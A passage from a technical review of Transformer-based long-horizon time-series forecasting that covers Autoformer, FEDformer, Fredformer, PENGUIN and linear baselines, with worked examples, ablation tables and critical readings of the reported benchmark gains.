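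The end of the window matters most for a forecast, and padding gives the last value 13 of the 25 places in the average there. If the window ends on an evening peak of 60 and the previous 12 hours averaged 50, the trend at that point is 55.2, so the block assigns about half of the 10-unit rise to the trend.

### Trend in the encoder and the decoder

Most Transformers that use decomposition before 2021 did it once, as preparation. Autoformer puts the block inside the network, after every main operation. An encoder layer computes

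$$S^{1} = \text{Season}\big(\text{AutoCorr}(X)+X\big), \qquad S^{2} = \text{Season}\big(\text{FeedForward}(S^{1})+S^{1}\big),$$

where Season keeps the seasonal output of the block. The encoder throws both trend outputs away, so what it hands to the decoder describes only the repeating part of the past.

Removing the trend makes the period easier to find. Wang and colleagues explain that a trend keeps the autocorrelation positive (or negative) over many successive lags, while a fixed season produces peaks at multiples of its period. In a series with a strong trend, short lags can therefore have higher autocorrelation than the one-day lag.

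The decoder starts with two sequences. Suppose the model has a 96-hour window and must forecast 96 hours. The seasonal sequence holds the seasonal part of the last 48 known hours, followed by 96 zeros. The trend sequence holds the trend of the same 48 hours, followed by 96 copies of the window's mean. Each decoder layer then performs three operations: Auto-Correlation within the decoder, Auto-Correlation with the encoder's output, and a feed-forward step. After each one, a decomposition block passes the seasonal part on and moves the trend part to a running total:

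$$T^{l} = T^{l-1} + W_1T^{l,1} + W_2T^{l,2} + W_3T^{l,3}.$$

The $W$ matrices are learned, and $l$ is the layer index. The forecast is the sum of the final trend and a linear map of the final seasonal part. The decoder's initial trend estimate is a flat line at the window's average, which the layers gradually correct.

### Auto-Correlation

The layer that takes the place of self-attention scores lags instead of pairs of time steps. For a series of length $L$, the autocorrelation at lag $\tau$ is

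$$R(\tau) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} x_t\,x_{t-\tau},$$

where an index that falls off the start of the window continues from its end. The layer works as follows.

1. Learned matrices turn the input into queries, keys and values, as in self-attention.
2. The layer computes $R(\tau)$ between queries and keys for every lag at once. It takes the Fourier transform of both, multiplies one by the complex conjugate of the other, and transforms the product back.
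3. It keeps the $k = \lfloor c\log L\rfloor$ lags with the largest $R$, where $c$ is a setting between 1 and 3.
4. A softmax over those $k$ scores gives one weight per lag.
5. For each lag, it shifts the whole sequence of values by $\tau$ steps, and it adds up the shifted copies with their weights.

The series 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 has a period of four steps. Its Fourier transform has only two nonzero entries, both equal to 4. Squaring them gives 16, and transforming back and dividing by 8 gives $R(\tau) = 0.5\cos(\pi\tau/2)$. So $R(4) = 0.5$, $R(2) = -0.5$ and $R(1) = 0$. With $c=1$ the layer keeps two lags, 4 and 8. Shifting by either lag leaves the series unchanged, because 4 is its period and 8 is the window length, so the output equals the input.

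The decoder forecasts with the same calculation. To predict the next four values, its queries hold the last four known values followed by four zeros (1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Leaving out the learned matrices, the keys and values hold the original eight values, which come from the encoder. Lags 4 and 8 again score highest, and the weighted average of the shifted values is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0. The last four entries are the forecast, which the layer copied from one and two periods earlier.

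Auto-Correlation doesn't use the strong negative score at lag 2, because it keeps only the largest scores and its softmax can't produce a negative weight. Half a period back, the series is an exact upside-down copy of itself, which a linear forecaster could exploit with a weight of −1.

The Fourier transform takes a number of operations proportional to $L\log L$. The shifts do too, because there are about $\log L$ of them and each moves $L$ values. For a 96-step window and $c=1$, the layer averages four shifted copies, while self-attention computes 9,216 scores per head.

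Autoformer's auto-correlation layer gives each lag the same weight at every position, so it cannot treat time steps differently. It behaves like an attention matrix whose entries are constant along each diagonal. Rotating the whole window rotates the output, but any other reordering changes the scores, which is consistent with Autoformer's sensitivity to shuffled hourly data.

The wraparound at the ends of the window causes problems when the window isn't a whole number of periods. Suppose the example has two more values, making it 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. The average product over pairs that are actually four steps apart is still 0.5. But four of the ten products now compare the start of the window with its end, where the cycle is out of step, and $R(4)$ drops to 0.1. $R(6)$ is also 0.1, although a six-step shift inverts the cycle. When the layer shifts the values, those pushed past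 one end of the window reappear at the other, which *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (2025) describes as rotating the series. The early part of the output therefore averages in the latest values.

The standard 96-step window holds exactly four days of hourly data, so it avoids this problem for daily cycles. On the Weather dataset, the same window covers less than a day, so the layer can't find the daily lag.

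### The 38% improvement

*Autoformer* reports 38% lower error on average across six benchmarks. The average uses one comparison per dataset with the best earlier result, at a horizon of 336 steps for five datasets and 60 weeks for influenza-like illness. The baselines were three Transformers (Informer, the LogSparse model of Li and colleagues, and Reformer, which groups similar queries and keys to save memory), two recurrent models and a convolutional one. The MSE fell from 1.334 to 0.339 on ETTm2 and from 1.357 to 0.509 on Exchange-Rate. On both datasets the best baseline did worse than a constant forecast, whose MSE would be about 1, and these two datasets account for more than half of the average reduction. The reductions were 18% on Electricity and 15% on Traffic.

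The 38% was a large gain over the Transformers of 2021, but the comparison included no simple linear model. The ablations (tests that remove or swap one part of a model) are more informative about what worked. Their results are MSE values on ETTm2 with a 96-step window.

| Model | Horizon 336 | Horizon 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 1.413 | 2.672 |
| Two Transformers, one for each precomputed part | 0.665 | 3.200 |
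| Transformer with decomposition blocks inside | 0.375 | 0.537 |
| Autoformer, with Auto-Correlation as well | 0.339 | 0.422 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the decomposition architecture. Auto-Correlation lowered the remaining error by 10% and 21%, a useful but much smaller gain. Splitting the series beforehand and training two separate models was much less reliable, and at 720 steps it did worse than not splitting.

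FEDformer, the best-known successor of Autoformer, came from a different team a year later. Its experiments cast doubt on how general the gain from Auto-Correlation was.

### FEDformer

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *FEDformer*, kept Autoformer's encoder and decoder and changed both of its main components. (This is a third team led by a Zhou, separate from the one behind *Informer* and the one behind the theorem on autoregressive data.)

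Their decomposition block runs several moving averages of different widths and mixes them with weights that depend on the data:

$$X_{\text{trend}} = \text{Softmax}(L(x)) * F(x).$$

$F$ is the set of averages and $L$ is a learned map that scores them. With widths of 24 and 168 hours, for example, the network could put most weight on the wider average and so leave the weekly cycle in the seasonal part. On the ETT and Weather data, the mixture lowered the error by an average of 2.96% compared with a single width. The mixture still blurs sudden jumps, because a weighted mixture of moving averages is still a moving average.

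The other change moves the sequence operations into the frequency domain. FEDformer takes the Fourier transform of the window and keeps 64 of its frequencies, chosen at random before training. The next step depends on the layer's position in the model.

- In place of self-attention, the layer multiplies each kept wave by its own learned matrix, sets the other waves to zero, and transforms back. There are no queries or keys, so this is a learned linear filter.
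- Between decoder and encoder, the layer does compute attention, but its tokens are waves. A query is one frequency of the decoder sequence and a key is one frequency of the encoder's output. The weights come from a softmax or a tanh, depending on the dataset.

A second version of the model uses wavelets, which can pick up local structure because they are short waves with a position in time as well as a frequency.

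Since each wave extends over the whole window, every token holds information about all the time steps. Zhou and colleagues give this as the main difference from Autoformer, which works on time segments of the series. With a fixed number of waves, computation grows linearly with the window length.

### Choosing frequencies at random

The obvious way to choose 64 waves would be to keep the slowest and drop the fast ones as noise. Zhou and colleagues argue that some fast changes mark important events and that a random subset represents the series better. Their theorem arranges the Fourier coefficients of many series in a matrix $A$, with one row per series and one column per frequency. Let $A_k$ be the best approximation of $A$ with rank $k$, and let $P(A)$ be the part of $A$ that the randomly chosen columns can reconstruct. Then, under a condition on how evenly the information is spread over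 the columns,

$$|A - P(A)| \le (1+\epsilon)\,|A - A_k| \quad\text{with high probability if}\quad s = O(k^2/\epsilon^2),$$

where $s$ is the number of columns chosen. Ignoring the constant, 64 columns would suffice for rank 4 with $\epsilon = 0.5$. The guarantee rests on the columns resembling one another, so that the chosen ones can stand in for the rest. A daily cycle concentrated at a single frequency is close to the opposite case.

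FEDformer's random selection leaves out a larger share of frequencies in longer sequences. A real-valued window of 96 steps has only 49 distinct frequencies, so the default of 64 keeps practically all of them in the encoder. At a horizon of 720, the decoder sequence has 768 steps and 385 frequencies, and each has about a one in six chance of being kept. In hourly data, the daily cycle falls on exactly one of the 385. Neighbouring frequencies can approximate it for a while, but FEDformer's ability to produce a clean daily wave over 30 days depends partly on whether the daily frequency is drawn.

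In the paper's own test on the four ETT datasets, with between 2 and 256 waves, choosing waves at random worked better than choosing the slowest ones. Adding more waves stopped helping beyond a certain number.

### What FEDformer's results support

With a 96-step window, FEDformer's MSE across six datasets was 14.8% below Autoformer's when forecasting all variables and 22.6% below when forecasting one. The next table gives MSE, averaged over four horizons, for an ablation that swaps the layers inside the model. The full-attention version evidently keeps the decomposition blocks, since its error is much lower than a plain Transformer's.

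| Within encoder and decoder | Between decoder and encoder | ETTm1 | ETTm2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Full attention | 0.532 | 0.353 |
| Auto-Correlation | Auto-Correlation | 0.624 | 0.324 |
| Frequency filter | Auto-Correlation | 0.455 | 0.406 |
| Auto-Correlation | Frequency attention | 0.549 | 0.313 |
| Frequency attention | Frequency attention | 0.559 | 0.307 |
| Frequency filter | Frequency attention | 0.448 | 0.305 |

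Auto-Correlation beat full attention on ETTm2, the dataset used in Autoformer's own ablation, but its average error was 17% higher than full attention's on ETTm1. Both datasets record the same kind of measurement at 15-minute intervals. The two best versions on ETTm1 use the learned filter, which does not compare parts of the series with each other. The filter with Auto-Correlation has a poor average on ETTm2 because of a single bad result at 720 steps (0.761), so individual training runs clearly affect these results.

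Zhou and colleagues also checked whether forecasts look like the past, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether two samples could come from the same distribution. The more alike the samples are, the higher the p-value. At a horizon of 96 steps on ETTm1, the p-value between the input window and the forecast was 0.009 for a plain Transformer, 0.020 for Autoformer and 0.048 for FEDformer. The p-value between the input and the true future was 0.023, so FEDformer's forecasts resembled the past more than the real future did. This was true at all four horizons on ETTm1, but on ETTm2 FEDformer's values were slightly below those of the true future. Zhou and colleagues read the higher p-values as a success for decomposition, but they may simply reflect a model that repeats its input.

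### Frequency bias

Forecasters that work in the time domain tend to get some waves right and ignore others. Piao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fredformer*, call this frequency bias. They measure it with the relative error of each wave,

$$\Delta_k = \frac{|a'_k - \hat a_k|}{|\hat a_k|},$$

where $\hat a_k$ is the Fourier coefficient of the true future at frequency $k$ and $a'_k$ is that of the forecast. A value of 0 means that the model reproduces the wave exactly, and a forecast that leaves it out entirely scores 1.

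In one test, PatchTST was trained on a generated series of 10,000 steps made from three waves of different strength. After 50 epochs, the relative error was about 0.01 for the strongest wave, which was also the slowest, and almost 0.95 for the weakest. When the strengths were reversed, so that the fastest wave was the strongest, the model learned the fastest wave best.

The reversed test shows a preference for strong waves, whether they are slow or fast. According to the theorem of Shin and colleagues, however, repeated attention acts as a low-pass filter, which should weaken fast waves regardless of their strength. The two effects are easy to confuse because the slow waves in most real series are also the strong ones.

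A model can favor strong waves without any special property of attention. Mean squared error splits into a separate term for each frequency, and missing a wave of amplitude $a$ completely adds $a^2/2$ to the error. Missing a daily cycle of amplitude 10 therefore adds 100 times as much error as missing an hourly ripple of amplitude 1, and gradient descent reduces the larger error first. A linear model trained in the same way should learn the waves in the same order. The experiment didn't include such a model, so it can't show how much attention adds to the bias.

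The bias isn't always harmful. If the weak waves are noise, a model that ignores them forecasts better. Piao and colleagues therefore consider only key components, which have a high amplitude within their part of the spectrum and appear in both the past and the future.

### Equalising the spectrum and filtering it

Fredformer, their remedy, treats the parts of the spectrum as separate problems.

1. It takes the Fourier transform of each variable's window.
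2. It cuts the spectrum into short bands of neighbouring frequencies.
3. It normalises each band, so that the largest coefficient in a quiet band is as large as that in a loud one.
4. Within each band, attention compares the variables with one another. Bands never compete for attention.
5. A linear layer combines the bands, and an inverse transform produces the forecast.

A preliminary test with four waves shows why the model works on the coefficients directly. Equalising the strengths and then transforming back to a time series lowered the errors on the three weaker waves, but those errors stayed high. Giving the Transformer the equalised coefficients instead lowered them much more.

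With a 96-step window, Fredformer's MSE, averaged over four horizons, was 0.435 on ETTh1, compared with 0.469 for PatchTST and 0.454 for iTransformer. On Weather, Fredformer's MSE was 0.246, compared with 0.259 for PatchTST and 0.258 for iTransformer. iTransformer was slightly better than Fredformer on Traffic, at 0.428 against 0.431. FEDformer was almost as good as Fredformer on ETTh1, at 0.440, but its MSE was 0.309 on Weather and 0.610 on Traffic.

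Removing the banding and normalisation raised the error on ETTm1 from 0.384 to 0.539, while removing the attention between variables raised it only to 0.418. Narrow bands also did better than wide ones. In a test on ETTh1, the MSE was 0.417 with bands of eight frequencies and 0.449 with the whole spectrum as one band.

*Filter then Attend*, published at a signal processing conference in 2026, takes a much lighter approach. The method leaves the Transformer as it is and inserts a learned filter between the embedding and the first attention layer:

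$$\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(W)\cdot\mathcal{F}(Y)\big).$$

$Y$ is the embedded input, $W$ is a set of trainable parameters, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform. Multiplying the transforms of $Y$ and $W$ lets the filter strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and adds only 1,000 to 2,000 parameters. On the artificial signal of three sine waves, the filter cut iTransformer's MSE from 0.1 to 0.00026. The gains on real data are far smaller. The table shows MSE averaged over four horizons. FilterNet is an earlier model that applies a learned filter and then a feed-forward network, without attention.

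| Dataset | PatchTST | With filter | iTransformer | With filter | FilterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.469 | 0.428 | 0.454 | 0.452 | 0.436 |
| Weather | 0.259 | 0.244 | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.247 |
| Electricity | 0.208 | 0.180 | 0.178 | 0.173 | 0.202 |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.367 | 0.358 | 0.360 | 0.327 | 0.361 |
| Solar energy | 0.270 | 0.238 | 0.233 | 0.232 | 0.336 |
| Traffic | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.428 | 0.424 | 0.521 |

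Across nine datasets and three Transformers, the filter lowered the error in 24 of 27 cases, made no difference in two and raised it in one. The average reduction was 5.5% for PatchTST, 2.1% for iTransformer and about 1% for Leddam, which already has a learned decomposition. On ETTh1 and Weather, PatchTST with a filter matched or slightly beat Fredformer, which needed a new architecture.

It is less certain that the filter works by undoing a bias against high frequencies. The filter acts on the embedded tokens, and in iTransformer the embedding has already mixed all 96 time steps, so a frequency along a token's entries doesn't correspond to a period such as an hour or a day. The filter may help partly as an extra layer that mixes each token's entries and takes little compute.

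### Drifting and overlapping periods

A lag search assumes that the period stays the same. Suppose a pump cycles every 37 minutes throughout the input window, then slows to 40. A model that copies at lag 37 is three minutes early in the first new cycle and six minutes early in the second. By the seventh, it forecasts peaks where the troughs fall. Auto-Correlation can adapt only a little, because it applies one set of lags to the whole window, and during training it picks the same lags for every window in a batch. CAPS tries to follow cycles that speed up or slow down by using a learned clock, which lets some steps count for more time than others.

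Series with several periods pose a different problem. In hourly data, Auto-Correlation can keep both the daily lag (24) and the weekly lag (168) if the window is long enough. But it gives each lag a single weight for all positions, so at lag 24, Sunday's demand contributes to Monday with the same weight as Tuesday's does to Wednesday. Ordinary attention can vary the weights by day if the tokens carry calendar information.

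Autocorrelation also measures only linear dependence. Wang and colleagues point out that a series can have zero autocorrelation at every lag and still depend nonlinearly on its past, in which case searching for high values of $R(\tau)$ would not detect the dependence.

### Series with no period

Exchange rates have no fixed cycle, and *Autoformer* cites its lower error on them as evidence that the model can forecast series without one. The FEDformer paper makes the same argument. But both papers' main comparisons were with other neural networks and included no simple linear model. In *PENGUIN*, Sun, Chen and Sun (2025) retrained a wider range of models with a 336-step window. On Exchange-Rate, Autoformer had an average MSE of 0.732 and FEDformer 0.769, compared with 0.376 for DLinear and 0.285 for the best linear model.

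Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable spectra. In a series without a real period, each window has different strong frequencies, so what a model learns about them in one window doesn't carry over to the next. *Autoformer* likewise acknowledges that the model's performance may suffer when a series has weak temporal coherence.

The decoder's starting point probably contributes too. If a currency rises steadily from 1.00 to 1.10 over the window, the best simple forecast is close to 1.10, but the decoder's future trend starts at the window's mean of 1.05. The layers have to learn from data how to make up the missing 0.05, and the gap differs from window to window. A longer window puts the mean further from the latest value, which would fit both models doing worse with a 336-day window than in the original results with a 96-day window (0.613 for Autoformer and 0.519 for FEDformer).

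### Periods written into attention

Recent designs mostly keep ordinary attention and tell it the period. The BTA method of Lan and colleagues mixes periodic and local curves for each window. PENGUIN is simpler and fixes the periods for each dataset in advance, for example 24 and 168 hours for Traffic. It starts from patch tokens with a causal mask and adds a penalty to the attention score:

$$B_{ij} = -m\,\min(u,\;P-u), \qquad u = |i-j| \bmod P.$$

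Here $P$ is the period in tokens, $|i-j|$ is the distance between two tokens, and $m$ is a fixed slope that differs between heads. The penalty is zero at distances of 0, $P$, $2P$ and so on, and largest halfway between them. ALiBi's penalty instead keeps growing with distance.

To handle several periods, PENGUIN divides its attention heads into groups, one per period, and can reserve another group for a plain distance penalty. Heads in a group share their keys and values, and this sharing cut the training time per step on Traffic by 13%.

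With a new patch every eight hours, a day is 3 tokens and a week is 21. The daily penalty can therefore only be 0 or 1 times the slope. If 12 heads form two groups, the steepest slope is about 0.4, so a patch at the wrong time of day keeps at least 67% of its weight. The weekly penalty reaches 10 times the slope and can cut a weight to 2%. The daily penalty is therefore weak, and the ablation shows correspondingly modest improvements in MSE, measured with a 336-step window and averaged over four horizons.

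| Added penalty | Traffic | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.407 | 0.171 |
| Distance only | 0.396 | 0.169 |
| Daily | 0.392 | 0.166 |
| Weekly | 0.392 | 0.166 |
| Daily and weekly | 0.390 | 0.165 |
| Daily, weekly and distance | 0.387 | 0.166 |

On Traffic, a plain recency bias accounted for more than half of the total improvement. On Electricity, the periodic penalties contributed more than the recency bias, although the results there range over only 0.006.

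Sun and colleagues also gave the model wrong periods. On ETTm1, where a day has 96 steps, the correct period gave an MSE of 0.343, no period gave 0.349, and four wrong periods gave between 0.347 and 0.349. The wrong periods therefore brought little or no benefit but did no harm, presumably because the content scores can outweigh such mild penalties. The same test on Traffic is less informative, since the "wrong" periods of 72, 96 and 144 hours are all whole numbers of days.

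Over nine datasets, PENGUIN's average MSE was 0.300, against 0.317 for CycleNet, a small model that learns one repeating template per dataset and forecasts what remains after subtracting it. More than a third of that difference comes from Exchange-Rate, where PENGUIN has no period to use and relies on the distance penalty alone. CycleNet had the lower error on Electricity, 0.160 against 0.165. Adding CycleNet's template to PENGUIN lowered the error by about 1% on Electricity and on solar data but raised it by 3% on Traffic, so the two ways of encoding a period seem to provide much the same information.

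Patches and separate variables had already closed most of the gap between the models of 2021–2022 and PENGUIN. PatchTST, which uses both but has no periodic component, averages 0.321 over the same nine datasets, against 0.523 for Autoformer and 0.437 for FEDformer. This undermines Sun and colleagues' claim that PENGUIN's large lead over Autoformer and FEDformer comes from its explicit periods.

*PeriodNet* (2025) applies attention to adjacent periods, with a sparse variant, and redesigns the decoder to predict several periods together. At a horizon of 720 steps, its error was 22% lower than that of other models based on the conventional encoder-decoder design, a group that excludes encoder-only forecasters such as PatchTST.

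## Whether attention does the forecasting: linear models and ablations

Zeng and colleagues (2022) noticed that the non-Transformer baselines in papers such as Autoformer and FEDformer were all iterated forecasters, whose errors accumulate over a long horizon. They suspected that much of the Transformers' lead came from predicting all future steps at once. To test this, they compared five Transformers with the simplest direct forecaster they could build, a linear model, which the Autoformer and FEDformer comparisons had lacked.

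### The one-layer linear forecaster

The model multiplies the window by a matrix:

$$\hat{X}_i = WX_i.$$

$X_i$ holds the last $L$ values of variable $i$, $\hat{X}_i$ holds the forecast for the next $H$ steps, and $W$ has $H$ rows and $L$ columns. Each row contains the weights for one future step, so the forecast for six o'clock tomorrow is a fixed weighted sum of all $L$ values in the window. All variables share the same $W$, and no variable influences another's forecast. With 336 past steps and a horizon of 96, the model has 32,256 weights.

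This model has a separate weight for each lag, so it can learn to favour recent steps and the same hour yesterday, though neither preference is built in. Zeng and colleagues plotted the trained weights to check whether it did. On Exchange-Rate, the trend weights were largest for the most recent values. On Traffic, the latest value had large weights in forecasts for multiples of 24 hours ahead, and even larger ones in forecasts for whole weeks ahead.

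The DLinear variant splits the window into a trend and a remainder with Autoformer's 25-step moving average and applies a separate matrix to each. The NLinear variant subtracts the window's last value from every value in the window, applies the matrix, and adds the last value back.

DLinear can express exactly the same forecasts as the plain model. A moving average is itself a matrix $M$, so the forecast is

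$$\big(W_{\text{trend}}M + W_{\text{season}}(I-M)\big)X,$$

which is again one matrix times the window. The split only changes which solution training finds. NLinear, by contrast, restricts the model. Its forecast for step $h$ is $x_L + \sum_j w_{hj}(x_j - x_L)$, so the weights on the past values always add up to one. If every value in the window rises by 10, so does the forecast. This helps when the general level of a series differs between the training and test periods.

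### Results on nine datasets

The table shows MSE averaged over four horizons, which range from 24 to 60 weeks for influenza-like illness and from 96 to 720 steps for the other datasets. FEDformer was the strongest Transformer in the comparison. The last column shows the MSE of a forecast that repeats the latest value.

| Dataset | Linear | DLinear | NLinear | FEDformer | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
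| ETTh1 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 0.413 | 0.440 | 1.321 |
| ETTh2 | 0.454 | 0.431 | 0.343 | 0.434 | 0.536 |
| ETTm1 | 0.366 | 0.357 | 0.366 | 0.448 | 1.269 |
| ETTm2 | 0.283 | 0.267 | 0.258 | 0.305 | 0.385 |
| Weather | 0.246 | 0.246 | 0.254 | 0.309 | 0.353 |
| Electricity | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.169 | 0.214 | 1.612 |
| Traffic | 0.434 | 0.434 | 0.433 | 0.610 | 2.770 |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.385 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.519 | 0.344 |
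| Illness | 2.194 | 2.169 | 1.731 | 2.847 | 6.546 |

The best of the three linear models had a lower error than FEDformer in all 36 combinations of dataset and horizon. Zeng and colleagues report that the error was 20% to 50% lower in most cases, and it was at least 20% lower in 21 of the 36. The smallest gain was under 1%, on ETTh1 at 96 steps. Choosing the best of three models by test error slightly favours the linear models. But NLinear by itself had a lower average error than FEDformer on every dataset, while the plain linear model had a higher one on ETTh1 and ETTh2.

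On the Exchange-Rate dataset, even repeating the last value beat every Transformer. Zeng and colleagues think the Transformers had fitted sudden, meaningless changes in the training data and so predicted the wrong trends.

The linear models were also far smaller and faster. On Electricity with a 96-step window and a 720-step horizon, DLinear had 139,700 parameters and took 0.4 milliseconds per forecast, while FEDformer had 20.7 million parameters and took 40.5 milliseconds. A plain Transformer took 26.8 milliseconds, less than Informer (49.3) or Autoformer (164.1), which both replace full attention with methods designed to need less computation.

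### Unequal look-back windows

The comparison is uneven because the linear models received 336 past steps as input and the Transformers only 96, as the paper states in its appendix. Zeng and colleagues chose these lengths to get the best results from each kind of model, since linear models underfit short windows and the Transformers tended to overfit long ones.

They supported this choice with a separate experiment that varied the window from 24 to 720 steps. The linear models improved markedly with longer windows on most datasets, including Traffic and ETTm1, while the Transformers' errors mostly fluctuated or rose. Longer windows did not help on Exchange-Rate, which the paper attributes to how little signal financial data contain.

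The results are more mixed when both models use the same 96-step input window. FEDformer was slightly ahead on ETTh1, with an average MSE of 0.440 against 0.458 for the plain linear model, but the linear model was far ahead on Exchange-Rate, with 0.326 against 0.519. On both datasets, the plain linear model did better with 96 steps than with 336.

Zeng and colleagues also moved the 96-step input window 96 steps further into the past and forecast the same 720 future steps. On Electricity, FEDformer's error rose only from 0.251 to 0.265 and Autoformer's from 0.255 to 0.287. On Traffic, FEDformer's rose from 0.631 to 0.645, and Autoformer's hardly changed. They conclude that these models extract only patterns that are the same in both windows, such as the daily cycle. However, most of a 720-hour horizon is weeks ahead, where an extra four-day delay should matter little to any model. The test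 also had no linear model for comparison.

### Reducing Informer to a linear layer

A third experiment avoids the problem of unequal windows by giving every model a 96-step window. Zeng and colleagues simplified Informer in stages. They replaced each self-attention layer with a linear layer, then removed the feed-forward layers and other parts, and finally removed the embedding. The table shows MSE averaged over the four horizons.

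| Model | ETTh1 | Exchange-Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Informer | 1.040 | 1.550 |
| Linear layers in place of attention | 0.799 | 1.396 |
| Embedding and linear layer | 0.753 | 0.983 |
| Linear layer only | 0.458 | 0.326 |

Each simplification lowered the average error, which is presented in the paper as a sign that self-attention is unnecessary on these benchmarks. However, replacing attention accounts for less than half of the gain. It reduced the error by 23% on ETTh1 and 10% on Exchange-Rate, while removing the embedding cut the remaining error by 39% and 67%, respectively.

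Informer's embedding combines all the variables at one time step into a single vector, while the linear layer handles each variable separately. The last stage of the experiment therefore also introduced channel independence, which Nie and colleagues later found to be a large advantage on the Traffic dataset. The linear layer beats Informer, but this result doesn't establish that attention is the main reason.

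### Patches and tuned windows

PatchTST was the strongest Transformer response to the linear models. With the same 336-step window, its average error was 9% lower than the best linear model's on Traffic and 2% lower on Electricity. A longer window also helped Nie and colleagues' version that used single-step tokens and processed each variable separately, so the earlier Transformers may have failed on long windows because they mixed the variables, not because they used attention between time steps.

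Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues point out in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* that iTransformer popularised a fixed lookback window of 96 steps for all models. This puts models that treat variables separately, such as DLinear and PatchTST, at a disadvantage, because they need a long history to make up for ignoring the other variables.

Abdelmalak and colleagues instead tuned the window for each model, dataset and horizon, choosing among 96, 192, 336, 512 and 720 steps on validation data. Tuning selected 96 steps in only 11% of cases for models that treat variables separately, but 96 or 192 steps in 55% of cases for models that mix variables. The window also changed how the models ranked. On the Weather dataset, Crossformer, a Transformer that mixes variables, clearly beat the variable-mixing version of TimeMixer with 96 steps but fell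 behind it with 336.

The next table shows the tuned MSE averaged over four horizons. The TSMixer column is for a version that uses only feed-forward layers and treats variables separately.

| Dataset | PatchTST | TSMixer | DLinear | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.422 | 0.438 | 0.423 | 0.511 |
| ETTh2 | 0.365 | 0.378 | 0.507 | 0.363 |
| ETTm1 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.359 | 0.374 |
| ETTm2 | 0.258 | 0.257 | 0.289 | 0.257 |
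| Weather | 0.245 | 0.230 | 0.289 | 0.253 |
| Electricity | 0.159 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.220 |
| Traffic | 0.388 | 0.407 | 0.426 | out of memory |

Among ten model versions, PatchTST had the best average rank at 2.14, followed by TSMixer at 2.71, while DLinear averaged 5.43. These rankings depend partly on how well the tuning worked. iTransformer's tuned error on Electricity is 0.220, but it was 0.178 in Lan and Oermann's comparison with a fixed 96-step window, which the tuning here could also have chosen. DLinear's 0.289 on Weather is also well above the 0.246 that Zeng and colleagues obtained. Twenty trials per setting, with layer counts from 1 to 10 and dropout rates up to 0.9, were evidently too few to find the best hyperparameters for some models.

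*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that long-term forecasting has no champions, describes a benchmark in which PatchTST and iTransformer swapped places after tuning. With one shared set of settings, iTransformer came first with an MSE of 0.342 and PatchTST third with 0.373. With tuned settings, PatchTST came first with 0.305, ahead of N-BEATS, a feed-forward network, at 0.313 and iTransformer at 0.317. The benchmark's creators took the results as proof that the Transformers were superior, but *Position* questions this conclusion because the margins are so small.

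### Replacing the attention matrix

Even a clear lead for PatchTST could come from its patches, normalisation and separate treatment of each variable rather than from its attention. Liang and colleagues therefore replaced only the matrix of attention weights, using one of four substitutes.

- A zero matrix makes the attention output zero, so only the residual connection carries the token forward and each block reduces to its feed-forward layer.
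- An identity matrix lets each token attend only to itself. The layer keeps its learned matrices, but tokens exchange no information.
- An average matrix gives every token the same weight, so each output contains the same mixture whatever the tokens hold.
- A fixed trainable matrix learns one set of weights for all windows. It can favour particular lags but can't respond to content.

These are the results for PatchTST with the first three substitutes, as MSE averaged over four horizons.

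| Dataset | Attention | Identity | Zero | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.471 | 0.424 | 0.429 | 0.454 |
| ETTh2 | 0.384 | 0.359 | 0.361 | 0.365 |
| ETTm1 | 0.368 | 0.356 | 0.355 | 0.362 |
| ETTm2 | 0.273 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.270 |
| Weather | 0.238 | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.232 |

Ordinary attention has the highest error on all five datasets, but this probably makes it look worse than it is. In the replacement test at the 96-step horizon, PatchTST with ordinary attention had an MSE of 0.404 on ETTh1 and 0.306 on ETTh2, compared with 0.381 and 0.290 for the identity version. In another experiment in the same paper, apparently at the same horizon, PatchTST with its attention intact had 0.383 and 0.277, which is about the same as the identity version on ETTh1 and better on ETTh2. It is safer to conclude that attention made no reliable difference on these datasets.

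On Electricity and Traffic, the zero matrix made forecasts slightly worse, while the average and the fixed trainable matrix did not. Sharing information across patches seems to improve forecasts on these larger datasets, but the weight given to each patch doesn't need to depend on the patches' content.

The paper reports the same pattern for iTransformer, but its detailed iTransformer results match the PatchTST results digit for digit, so they can't count as separate evidence. The results for Pathformer, a Transformer with several patch sizes, are independent, and in most cases removing attention had little effect.

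The pretrained forecasters Timer and Lag-Llama seem to depend on attention more than Liang and colleagues suggest when they describe the results as consistent with those for smaller models. Replacing Timer's attention with a zero matrix raised the MSE from 0.133 to 0.154 on Electricity (16%) and from 0.350 to 0.394 on Traffic (13%), while an average matrix raised it only to 0.135 and 0.358. For Lag-Llama, a zero matrix nearly quadrupled the error on exchange rates. An average matrix raised Lag-Llama's error by 36% on Electricity but lowered it by 42% on a series of airline passenger numbers.

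### Disturbing a trained model

Models trained with a substitute can learn to do without attention. To find out whether a finished PatchTST uses the attention it has learned, Liang and colleagues disturbed the weights after training:

$$A = (1-\alpha)\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + \epsilon\right) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\mathbf{1}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise scaled to the spread of the scores, $N$ is the number of tokens, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a matrix of ones. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 moves the weights towards a plain average, and raising the noise makes them random. A similar disturbance of the feed-forward layers served as a comparison.

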